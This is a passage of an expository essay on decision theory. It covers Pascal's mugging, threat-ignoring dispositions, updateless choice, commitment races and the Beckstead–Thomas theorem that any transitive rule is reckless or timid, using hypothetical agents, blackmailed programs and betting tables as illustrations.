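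Even without that argument, the threshold deals with the original mugging. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the agent ignores the stranger, Bostrom's mugger and the man in the pub, and still ignores them when they promise more.

The screen does less well against someone who knows how it works. An attacker who can get the agent to give his story a probability of one in a billion passes the screen, and if the agent has opted for unbounded utility, he can then ask for anything. Greater reliability makes this problem worse. Razdan suggests that a committee of independent agents can use a lower threshold, because a majority is much less likely to fail. For three agents that each fail with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The committee would therefore take Bostrom's mugger seriously and hand over the wallet, although each member alone would have kept it.

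The attacker can also cause harm through risks that fall below the threshold. A machine that makes a million decisions a second, each with a 10⁻¹¹ risk of disaster that it ignores, will cause about ten disasters in twelve days on average. Razdan says that specialists can analyse grave risks separately, with their own thresholds, but they would have to know which of the machine's routine decisions to examine.

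Razdan's two conditions on ε can conflict as well. To prevent the agent from ignoring every outcome of a lottery, he follows Smith in requiring that ε be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. In a lottery with a trillion equally likely prizes, ε can therefore be at most 10⁻¹², but it must be at least 10⁻¹⁰ to account for the chance of malfunction. He has not tested the design, and he leaves simulations with deceptive opponents to future work.

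Screening out small probabilities also doesn't help against the opponent who has committed himself to $9 of the $10, because his demand involves no small probability. A risk-weighted agent and one that follows stochastic dominance both take the remaining dollar. A 1 per cent quantiliser also takes it if at least one person in a hundred would. Like the naive maximiser, all of them start calculating only after he has made his demand.

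## Choosing policies instead of single acts

An agent could choose a policy, a plan that fixes what it will do in each situation before anyone makes a demand, instead of choosing one act at a time. A known policy of rejecting any share under $5 deters a demand for $9. But opponents make mistakes, and if one demands $9 anyway, the policy requires the agent to reject the remaining $1.

### Ignoring threats

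In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined people who can see one another's dispositions and never do what they believe will be worse for them. One of them then makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this harms him as well as his victim. The others can see this, so they believe him. He can demand the largest share of anything they produce together, and they are better off agreeing than getting nothing.

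The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows he will suffer for it. A threat-fulfiller who can see this disposition has no reason to threaten him, because the threat would be ignored and the threat-fulfiller would then have to carry it out, harming himself.

In Parfit's example, two people are on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that will destroy the island unless he regularly dials a secret number, so the other cannot escape by killing him. By threatening to set off the bomb, he forces the other to work as his slave, and he only has to leave the slave's life barely worth living. Parfit argues that the slave should make himself a threat-ignorer if he can. If death is worth 0 to the slave, slavery 1 and freedom 50, the change raises his expected utility as long as the chance that it gets him killed is below 98 per cent.

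At the end of the story, the master briefly forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become someone who would refuse, but he denies that the refusal itself was rational, because the slave knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one. To free himself, the slave may have had to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, but the usefulness of this belief does not make it true. Parfit says that if a false theory implied that we should make ourselves believe that the Earth was flat, that would not show that it was flat.

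The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) granted for the sake of argument that people can't fake a disposition because others would see through them, so it might be best for them to really have it. But he still denied that acting on it must be rational.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) reports that Gauthier later narrowed his view. On the narrower view, following a plan is rational only if the agent ends up better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This condition supports keeping promises. A traveller stranded in the desert who promised to pay a driver for rescuing him is better off paying than if he had promised nothing and died there. But the condition doesn't support ignoring threats, because the slave who refuses the coconut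 dies and is worse off than if he had never adopted a policy of ignoring threats. Similarly, a responder who turns down $1 is worse off than one who never had a policy. Under the narrower view the responder therefore takes the dollar, and an opponent who knows this can demand $9 again.

Parfit seems right about the slave's last act. But his argument is about what makes a choice right, and he agrees that it is best for the slave to be disposed to ignore threats. Someone designing an agent can accept all of this and still build one that ignores threats. The designer then needs a general way to decide which dispositions to build in.

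### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually discuss this conflict between acts and dispositions through Newcomb's problem. In a version by the philosopher James Joyce, which Greene quotes, a psychologist who predicts people's choices very accurately stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday he put $1 million in your account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, recommends accepting, because your choice can't change whether the $1 million is there and accepting gets you an extra $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that you do it, recommends refusing. If the psychologist is right 99 per cent of the time, people who refuse get $990,000 on average and people who accept get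 $11,000. Refusing has the higher average whenever he is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

The essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* defends people who accept the $1,000. A woman who takes it envies the disposition of someone who refused it, because that disposition led the psychologist to deposit the million, but she doesn't envy the refusal itself. She would like to have had the disposition and then taken the $1,000 anyway. As with Parfit's slave, the benefit comes from having the disposition, and the essay denies that this makes it reasonable to act on it later.

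### Updateless choice, step by step

An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a case of blackmail. An honest AI researcher has the source code of a stock-trading program and can predict perfectly what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure the program will pay.

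If the program chooses act by act and finds that the virus has been released, it pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

An updateless program starts from the two situations it could face, one where the virus is out and one where it isn't. Its possible policies differ only in whether it pays when the virus is out. If its policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the program loses $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher does nothing and the program loses nothing. So it adopts the policy of refusing, and only then uses its observation to pick out the act that the policy assigns to its situation. Soares and Fallenstein say that the program acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

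The program also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything. Suppose that some researchers release the virus whatever they predict, and that the program initially gave probability r to meeting one of them. Its expected losses, in millions of dollars, are

Policy of paying: 100

Policy of refusing: 150 × r

Refusing is better if r is below two thirds. With r at 0.1, the program expects to lose $15 million if it refuses and $100 million if it pays. If it finds that the virus is out, it knows the researcher is reckless, because a cautious one would have foreseen its refusal. It still refuses and loses $50 million more than it would have by paying, much as the slave died over a coconut. With r at 0.7, the program pays, so a cautious researcher who knows its prior can blackmail it.

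A case devised by the philosopher Will MacAskill illustrates this drawback more vividly. In one version, an agent must take one of two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the right box means a few hours of cleaning. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ predictions would have put the bomb there only if he expected the agent to see it and take the right box. A policy of taking the left box almost always avoids the cleaning and kills the agent with a probability of only 10⁻²⁴. An updateless agent may therefore see the bomb, take the left box and burn to death. A defender can reply that an agent with this policy will almost never see a bomb, but that does not help an agent that already sees one.

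### What the method takes as given

To choose updatelessly, an agent needs a prior, a set of policies and an account of what would follow from each policy. The prior matters a great deal, as the blackmail shows, and the agent may have to settle its policies while it still understands very little. *The Commitment Races problem* describes becoming updateless as "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

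The set of policies is hard to define for a program whose output is already determined, because it's unclear in what sense the program could have done anything else. Soares and Fallenstein leave this question open and assume that someone has already specified the available actions and observations. They also warn that the line between an agent and its surroundings can blur. In one experiment, an evolutionary search meant to produce an oscillating circuit instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

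Most of their paper is about how to work out what would follow from each policy. The obvious account, which counts only the effects a policy causes, fails if the researcher bases his prediction on an old copy of the program. Nothing the program does now can affect the copy, so on this account a policy of refusing doesn't prevent the blackmail, and the program pays.

The same problem arises when two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program gains 1 by defecting if we hold the other's choice fixed. But identical programs can't choose differently, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent must consider what would happen if its algorithm gave a particular output everywhere it runs.

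The easy case is an opponent that is an exact copy of the agent. Other opponents may run the same algorithm in another programming language, match the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time, or predict the agent from a rough model. The agent needs to know what each of these opponents would do under each policy it could choose, and Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory way to work that out.

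Their most precise attempt is a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to it. It chooses the first policy for which it finds a proof. When the researcher predicts from an old copy, the procedure gives the right answer because it can prove that a program that refuses will lose nothing.

However, a false statement logically implies anything. Suppose the procedure has to find the best policy for a simple program that always outputs "Low", when "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. Since the program provably never outputs "Medium", there is a proof that if it outputs "Medium", it earns 3. The procedure may therefore choose "Medium". The procedure avoids this error when it evaluates itself, but it still has to determine in every case whether a proof exists, which no computer can do. It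 also works poorly when outcomes depend on chance.

Even when the proofs are available, the original bargaining failure can recur. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human plays against a program that uses the proof-based procedure and can simulate him. He reasons that it will predict whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

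The agent would do no better with a policy of always writing 5, because the human hasn't examined its policy. He knows only that it predicts well, so he would still write 9, and both would get nothing. A policy deters opponents who respond to it, but someone who commits to $9 without looking at it can still get $9 from an agent that chooses the best policy against him.

### Refusing some of the time

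A rule from the discussion of commitment races deals with such demands by refusing them at random. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If the other player demands more than that, say d dollars, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/d. The demander's average gain is then slightly below d × 5/d, which is $5. The table shows the results if the responder subtracts one percentage point from 5/d:

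| Demand | Chance that the responder accepts | Demander's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 82.3% | $4.94 | $3.29 |
| $9 | 54.6% | $4.91 | $0.55 |

Each dollar the demander asks for above $5 slightly lowers his average payoff. If the responder accepted a demand of d dollars with probability exactly 5/d, the demander would average $5 from any demand of $5 or more, so he would have no reason not to ask for $9. Committing earlier doesn't help him either, because the responder's chance of accepting depends only on the size of the demand.

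The rule also allows more deals than a fixed minimum of $5. A player who demands $6 may honestly think that amount is fair. Under the rule, the two players still reach a deal more than four times in five, while with the fixed minimum they never do.

The same calculation shows how Parfit's slave could protect himself at less risk. Suppose the master values his own life at a million coconuts and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him one. If the slave refuses one such threat in a million, the master loses on average by making it. A slave who refused that rarely would almost certainly have survived the master's mistake. He has to refuse larger demands more often. If the master demands labour that he values half as much as his own life, the slave must refuse more than a third of the time.

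The rule still loses money against an opponent who will demand $9 whatever the responder does, because the responder averages 55 cents when it could have had a dollar. Whenever its random draw calls for refusal, it must give up a dollar it could take, so Parfit's objection applies to that act too.

The responder also has to know what is fair and how much the demander stands to gain. Suppose a backer has secretly promised the demander a bonus of $9 if he gets his $9. The deal is then worth $18 to him, and a 54.6 per cent chance of it is worth about $9.82, so he does much better than he would by asking for $5. If both players follow the rule but disagree about what is fair, they will sometimes both get nothing. Supporters of the rule expect the reasoning to extend to other problems, but they haven't derived it from a general theory of choice.

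### A built-in constraint

A broader proposal from the same discussion keeps the expected utility maximiser and adds a constraint against being exploited. A classifier estimates whether a course of action would amount to being exploited. The agent rules out any action that the classifier flags strongly enough and maximises expected utility among the rest. Unlike the refusal rule, this could also stop Bostrom's mugger, who makes no threat but profits at Pascal's expense. It wouldn't help Pascal decide which shop is safer, since nobody is exploiting him in that choice.

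The agent can be exploited whenever its classifier misses an exploitative offer. If the classifier flags any demand above $5, an opponent can propose an equal split plus a $4 fee for arranging the game. An opponent with a copy of the agent can test millions of offers on it until one gets through. The agent could treat any offer found this way as exploitation, but only if it knows or suspects that someone has a copy. A stricter classifier would stop more of these tricks but also block more honest trades.

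The designer could let the agent improve its classifier as it learns. The agent would then have to apply the classifier to its own reasoning about the changes, or an opponent could persuade the agent to give up its defences. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't protect the agent from someone who carries out a threat for no gain.

Another version of the proposal replaces the firm prohibition with a huge negative utility for being exploited. That brings back the problem of small probabilities. If the agent counts being exploited as a loss of $1 billion, a one-in-a-million chance that a seller is exploiting it outweighs any bargain worth less than $1,000. A mugger could even get the agent to pay for a slightly lower risk of being exploited by someone else.

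### Whether success generalises

A common argument for choosing by policy is that agents who do so end up richer. Greene compares this argument to a drug trial, in which the researcher varies the treatment and measures the result. If we vary only the act in Newcomb's problem and keep the deposit fixed, people who accept the $1,000 always end up $1,000 better off. If we vary the decision theory that people use, the deposit varies too, and those whose theory tells them to refuse usually get the million. Greene thinks the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is about which of these to vary. He favours varying the theory when the aim is to judge how rationally agents decide.

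But a theory that succeeds in one problem may fail in another. Evidential decision theorists do well in the original problem. If the psychologist instead tells people, before they choose, whether he has deposited the money, refusing no longer gives them any evidence about the deposit, so evidential decision theorists accept the $1,000. The psychologist foresees this and usually deposits nothing. Greene concludes that getting rich in the original problem doesn't vindicate their theory.

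Theories designed to do well in both versions also have problems. Edward McClennen's resolute choosers stick to their earlier plans, which also affects whether someone can lead them through a series of losing trades. But if a resolute chooser first hears of the prediction when the psychologist stops him in the street, he has no plan to stick to, so he accepts.

Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. Greene argues that they must judge strategies by their causal effects. Otherwise they would give up smoking even if they knew that smoking didn't cause cancer and that one condition caused both cancer and the urge to smoke. But a strategy of refusing the $1,000 can cause the deposit only if the agent adopts it before the prediction. If the psychologist is almost always right, the agent should refuse only if it initially gave a probability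 above one in a thousand to living before the prediction. It is hard to say what that probability should be for an agent with no evidence.

In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene proposed that agents follow the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning. In the later paper, he finds none of the theories he examines entirely satisfactory, and suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. In a fair test, as he defines it, agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and they are rewarded or punished for what they do or would do, not for the theory they hold.

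It is easy to construct a fair test that the refusers fail. Suppose an eccentric gives $1 million to anyone he predicts would accept $1 out of $10. He makes naive maximisers millionaires and gives nothing to responders with a firm minimum of $5. An updateless agent can include the eccentric in its prior, but then he may dominate its choice of policy. If it accepts harsh demands, it loses $4 to each bully it meets, who takes $9 instead of settling for $5. It should therefore accept them unless it expects to meet more than 250,000 bullies for each eccentric. If the eccentric's gift is 10³⁰ lives and the agent's utility is unbounded, it will give in to every bully because of the possible gift, even though the eccentric almost certainly doesn't exist.

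## Can any rule avoid both recklessness and timidity?

An updateless agent with unbounded utility is still reckless. It gives in to every bully in case it ever meets the eccentric, so a tiny probability can determine its policy, as in Pascal's wager. Limiting its utility would prevent this, but near the limit the agent would be timid, refusing to accept a slightly lower chance of success for a larger prize, however large. Choosing the limit more carefully can't solve the problem, because Beckstead and Thomas proved that any transitive ranking of uncertain prospects is either reckless or timid.

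### The devil's offers

In their example, someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. If she accepts, he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n trades, she has a ticket for 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
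|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade multiplies her expected number of years by 9.99 and raises her risk of dying that night by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Refusing any one of them seems overcautious. But after 50,000 trades she has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

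The general result covers any good that can come in ever larger finite amounts, such as years of life or lives saved. A rule for ranking prospects is

- reckless if, for any payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for certain;
- timid if, however strictly we define "slightly lower", there are a payoff x, a probability p and a slightly lower probability q such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q;
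- non-transitive if it ranks some A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

If a rule isn't timid, then on some definition of "slightly lower", say 0.1 per cent lower, a large enough prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability. So for any certain payoff, some larger payoff with probability 0.999 is better, a still larger one with probability 0.999² is better again, and so on. After 36,823 steps the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶, the chance Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", and further steps bring it as close to zero as you like. If the rule is transitive, it ranks the last prospect above the first, so it is reckless.

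Beckstead and Thomas assume that each probability counts as close to the ones just above and just below it. Once the probability is near some value p₀, the agent can therefore reach p₀ in one step and pass it in the next. Without this assumption, the permitted steps could get smaller and smaller, so that the probability approaches p₀ but never passes it.

The proof doesn't use utilities or expected values, so it also applies to rules that don't. It shows that no transitive rule can match both the intuition that Pascal should keep his wallet whatever the mugger offers and the intuition that the dying woman should accept each trade. It doesn't show which of these intuitions to give up.

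### Where the remedies fall

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without an upper limit | Reckless | A chance p of a prize beats a certain payoff if the prize is worth more than 1/p times as much |
| Expected utility with an upper limit | Timid | Near the limit, no prize makes up for a small fall in probability |
| Tail discounting | Timid | A prize just below the threshold never beats a gain just above it |
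| Ignoring improbable states | Non-transitive | Preferences can run in a circle |
| Risk-weighting without an upper limit on utility | Reckless | The prize has to be worth more than 1/r(p) times as much, but some prize always is |
| Stochastic dominance alone | Timid | The agent may refuse the long shot |

Even an extreme aversion to risk doesn't make a risk-weighted agent timid unless utility has a limit or r falls to zero. Stochastic dominance counts as timid because the definition of timidity requires only that the smaller prize be no worse, and that holds when the rule leaves the two options unranked. Quantilisers and agents that choose policies also have to rank uncertain results, so they have the same fault as whatever ranking they use.

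### The price of timidity

Timidity may seem acceptable when only the agent's own life is at stake, since ten billion happy years might be as much as anyone could want. In *Summary*, Francis considers timidity much harder to accept when the tickets save other people's lives and each trade saves ten times as many.

Beckstead and Thomas strengthen this objection with a rescue machine that has a 10 per cent chance of starting and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 lives in 99 starts out of 100 and 999 lives in the other. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. Each change seems to be an obvious improvement, but after 1,000 of them the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A rule that won't accept this final machine in place of the original must reject at least one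 of the changes. An agent whose utility for saving x lives is x/(x + 1000) would accept the final machine but still reject the seventh change. That change would save ten billion people instead of one billion in 99 starts out of 100, but 993 people instead of 994 in the other.

The agent can also be extremely averse to risk at ordinary probabilities. Suppose a fair coin gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the agent's limit, the agent will refuse to accept one extra second of misery on tails in return for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads. Tail discounting gives more sensible answers for a fair coin but behaves even more strangely near its threshold. If the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, that prospect ranks no higher than creating one life with a probability just above the threshold.

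Kosonen shows that an agent that adds up people's welfare but bounds the utility of the total can choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose a million people can each have ten good years for certain, or let one coin toss decide whether they all get 21 years or none. If we measure each person's prospects by expected years, the coin toss is better for everyone, at 10.5 years each. But if the utility of x total years is x/(x + 1,000,000), the certain years have an expected utility of 0.91 and the coin toss 0.48, so the agent chooses the certain years.

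Timidity doesn't even rule out long shots. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas call Lingering Doubt, the people of a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. They can give a modest benefit to everyone alive if the records are true, or the same benefit to a few people if the records are false. Suppose the utility of a total value x is x/(x + k), and the world's total is a million times k if the records are true but only k if they are false. A benefit then adds about 250 billion times as much utility if the records are false. If the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million, helping one person if the records are false is worth as much as helping about 250,000 people if they are true. The utopians may therefore choose to help the few, even though the records are almost certainly true and nearly everyone would go without the benefit.

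Timid rules also make local choices depend on distant events. The lives of the ancient Egyptians raised this problem for agents with bounded utility, and Beckstead and Thomas extend it to every timid rule. Suppose someone in another galaxy is trying to create n happy lives and has a probability p of succeeding. Here, we can choose a small project or a large one, whose results depend on the same random event:

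| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the other galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Small project here | 0 | n | 0 |
| Large project here | N | 0 | 0 |

Suppose p is more than a trillion times q, and N is a trillion times n. The large project is then clearly better, because it is more than a trillion times as likely to succeed and creates a trillion times as many lives. But if we also count the lives in the other galaxy, the small project gives n lives with probability p + q, and the large one gives n + N lives with the slightly lower probability p. For some values of n, p and q, a timid rule doesn't rank the large project higher, even though it would if the people in the other galaxy had never tried to create any lives.

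### The price of recklessness

Suppose an agent counts every happy year equally and has a St Petersburg ticket that pays 2ⁿ years if a coin first lands heads on toss n. If the game stopped after 101 tosses and paid nothing when they were all tails, the ticket would have an expected value of 101 years, so the agent would prefer it to 100 certain years. The full game never pays less than this shortened one and may pay more, so the agent prefers the full game to 100 years too. The same reasoning works for any finite number of years, and every possible payout is finite, so the agent prefers the ticket to anything it could pay.

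Two such tickets, A and B, that depend on separate coins are equally good, but whatever B turns out to pay, the agent would rather have A. This violates what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Cramer's player, who has bounded utility, avoids this problem because he values Cramer's version of the game at 13 coins, and many of its prizes are worth more than that.

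The conflict doesn't depend on expected utility. Under any reckless rule, a half chance of some prize x₁ is better than some payoff x₀ for certain, a quarter chance of some prize x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A game that offers a half chance of x₁, a quarter chance of x₂ and so on is then better than each of its own prizes. This follows from just transitivity and the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. A reckless agent that keeps transitivity must therefore give up either that principle or prospect-outcome dominance.

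Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. However many years of life are certain, a reckless agent would give them up for a tiny chance of a long enough finite life. An infinite life is better than a finite one, so the agent would also give them up for the same tiny chance of living for ever. The agent weighs the size of a prize against its probability when all prizes are finite, but once infinite prizes are possible, the probability of getting one outweighs every finite consideration. Bostrom's mugger assured Pascal that his powers were finite, but he could have promised eternal life instead of negotiating over a finite reward.

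Given one more plausible assumption, the agent will accept any finite loss to slightly raise its chance of an infinite payoff. Almost anything it does might change that chance, so it may have no idea what to do. Beckstead and Thomas allow that its behaviour might still be fairly normal, because helping our descendants to flourish may also be the best way to achieve infinite value, if that's possible at all. But the agent's reasons would be peculiar. Its main reason for not smoking would be that it might live until someone discovers how to make it immortal, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine infinity-obsessed descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. These descendants will probably spend almost everything on research into achieving it, instead of building a utopia, for as long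 as they have any doubt that it's impossible.

### Giving up transitivity

Someone who rejects transitivity, as the philosopher Larry Temkin does, can recommend each of the devil's trades while denying that the last ticket is better than the first. But the devil may offer all 50,001 tickets at once. If the woman ranks the first above the last, every ticket is worse than some other, so she needs a further rule to choose among them. The agent that ignored improbable states had the same difficulty with only three options. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to reject transitivity, though they think it would be fair to take rejecting it more seriously given the drawbacks of the alternatives.

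### The case for recklessness turns on itself

Defenders of recklessness often appeal to general principles, such as the idea that unaffected lives shouldn't matter. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell shows that several of these principles are incompatible with recklessness.

The case of the other galaxy relies on separability, the principle that if one local prospect is better than another, it is still better when we add the same distant prospect to both. Separability and stochastic dominance seem to make a very strong case for recklessness. Suppose one project here creates one life for certain, and another has a 40 per cent chance of creating three. A distant planet will gain no lives if the risky project would succeed, and otherwise is equally likely to gain one or two.

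| Total number of new lives | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safe project | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| With the risky project | 30% | 30% | 40% |

With the distant planet included, the risky project is better by stochastic dominance, so by separability it is also better without the planet. Kosonen sets out the general version, which works, given a suitable distant planet, for any probability p and any prize of more than 1/p lives. This is the same threshold at which a plain maximiser takes the risk. At the stranger's odds of 10⁻²⁰, a chance at just over 10²⁰ lives is better than one certain life.

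Russell uses a St Petersburg game to show that separability contradicts stochastic dominance. Let W be a game that creates 2ⁿ happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Games X and Y use the same tosses and one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, their outcomes are swapped.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
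|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X, if the extra coin lands heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, if the extra coin lands heads | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W twice | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Taken separately, X and Y each have a half chance of creating one life, a quarter chance of three, an eighth chance of seven, and so on. W offers one more life at each of these probabilities, so it is better than either. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land, so neither can be better than the other.

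Someone who wants to keep the argument for recklessness can restrict separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports the argument, but Russell asks what could justify it. The idea that distant events are irrelevant applies equally to prospects with infinitely many outcomes, where it leads to a contradiction. In a footnote that Russell quotes, Beckstead and Thomas had already allowed that modest violations of separability may be acceptable, and objected only to the dramatic ones that timidity leads to. The distinction has some force, since W is only one life better than X at each probability, while the timid agent passes up a trillion times as many lives. But if distant events can matter at all, we can't reject timidity merely because it makes them matter.

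Goodsell's *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (2020) describes a more vivid case. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, then presses a red or a blue button at random. Saturn's representative has arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn, where n is the number of tosses. Jupiter's representative must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. If she chooses red, exactly one planet will gain 2ⁿ people. If she chooses blue, there is an equal chance that both planets gain 2ⁿ people or that neither gains any.

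| New people in total | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter chooses red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Jupiter chooses blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The probabilities of larger numbers are also the same. If the new lives are good, stochastic dominance favours red, although choosing red makes no possible person more likely to exist or to live better. If the choice on Saturn had been red, the choice on Jupiter should have been blue. The right choice on Jupiter therefore depends on what happens on Saturn, even though neither planet affects the other. Goodsell concludes that the objection from ancient Egypt isn't decisive, because an agent that follows stochastic dominance may sometimes need to know about ancient Egypt too.

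A similar conflict arises with only two people, if their welfare can be any finite amount. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a half chance of 2 units of welfare, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. If they always get the same amount, their total is 4, 8, 16 and so on, with those same probabilities. Now suppose a coin toss decides which of them gets 2 units, while the other gets 4, 8, 16 and so on, again with those probabilities. Each person's chances are unchanged, but the total is now 6, 10, 18 and so on. Someone who adds up welfare must call this an improvement, although neither Ann nor Bob has better prospects.

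### Learning the result first

Wilkinson's Indus Valley case relies on a different principle, which Russell calls Negative Reflection. It says that if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is not better before the agent knows the answer. Wilkinson's opponent violates this principle by favouring the gamble while knowing that research into the Indus Valley would change their mind, whatever the research found.

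The reckless agent can also do better, by its own ranking, to avoid information. Suppose it can have either St Petersburg ticket A or ticket B, which follows the same payout rule using a separate coin and adds one year to the prize. The agent ranks B above A because B stochastically dominates A. But if it learns what B will pay before choosing, it will always take A, because the payout is a finite number of years and it prefers A to any finite number. Since it now ranks A below B, it does better not to find out.

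Russell proves that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together rule out recklessness. Wilkinson's argument needs both as premises, so it can't support recklessness in the way he intended. But opponents of recklessness can't simply appeal to Negative Reflection, because the agent in the Indus Valley case also violates it. That agent can comply only by giving up some other premise, such as the claim that known distant lives never affect a ranking.

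Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, find that people with St Petersburg preferences can't give the St Petersburg gamble any value that an outcome could have. Their preferences also violate versions of the independence axiom and of Savage's Sure Thing Principle that cover infinitely many possibilities. The ordinary Sure Thing Principle requires that if two options are equally good unless some event happens, the agent ranks them by how good they are if it does. An unbounded maximiser who criticises risk-weighted agents for violating the ordinary principle therefore violates its infinite version.

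The forum post *utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* uses this result to argue against maximising expected total welfare, and a commenter replies that utility could simply be bounded. The October 2025 post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* accepts a limit on utility partly because of diminishing improvements. Diminishing improvements alone don't prevent recklessness, though, because logarithmic utility also has them but has no upper limit.

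Russell builds a new argument on the ordinary Sure Thing Principle, which is compatible with recklessness. Together with stochastic dominance, some weaker assumptions and the claim that known distant lives never affect a ranking, it implies that an agent must be reckless about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. For example, suppose an agent's utility for n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, with unhappy lives counted as negative. For happy lives, this rises from −1 towards a limit of 0, so the agent is not reckless about them. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, so the number of ancient Egyptians doesn't affect the ranking. But ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024 and twenty have a utility of about −1,050,000. The agent is therefore reckless about unhappy lives, and would rather have ten for certain than a one-in-a-thousand chance of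 twenty.

Russell considers several ways out, each of which gives up something plausible:

| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Recklessness | Separability and Negative Reflection in their general forms |
| Separate limits on the value of near and distant events | The idea that enough extra good in one place can always make up for a loss in another |
| One limit on the total value of the world | The idea that known distant lives never affect a ranking |
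| Stochastic dominance alone | Separability and many comparisons between options |

He thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them. His results seem to favour the two positions with limits, because simple general principles now give recklessness much less support, while bounded utility is compatible with unrestricted Negative Reflection. But none of the theorems shows how high a limit should be, and whether Pascal buys the pint depends on that.

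## Does abandoning the rule expose an agent to certain loss?

Each of these positions gives up a principle that sounds reasonable, and defenders of expected utility argue that a trader can exploit an agent that does so. They mainly appeal to the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. Every alternative to the rule violates at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so if violating any one of them made an agent vulnerable to a money pump, every alternative would expose the agent to a certain loss.

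*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens in 1955 with a dean who has three job contracts on his desk and lets a candidate swap one for another for $20. If the candidate's preferences among the contracts run in a circle, he will keep paying to swap until he holds the contract he started with. Tail discounting and risk-weighted utility don't produce circular preferences, but both violate independence, and exploiting that violation requires a different money pump.

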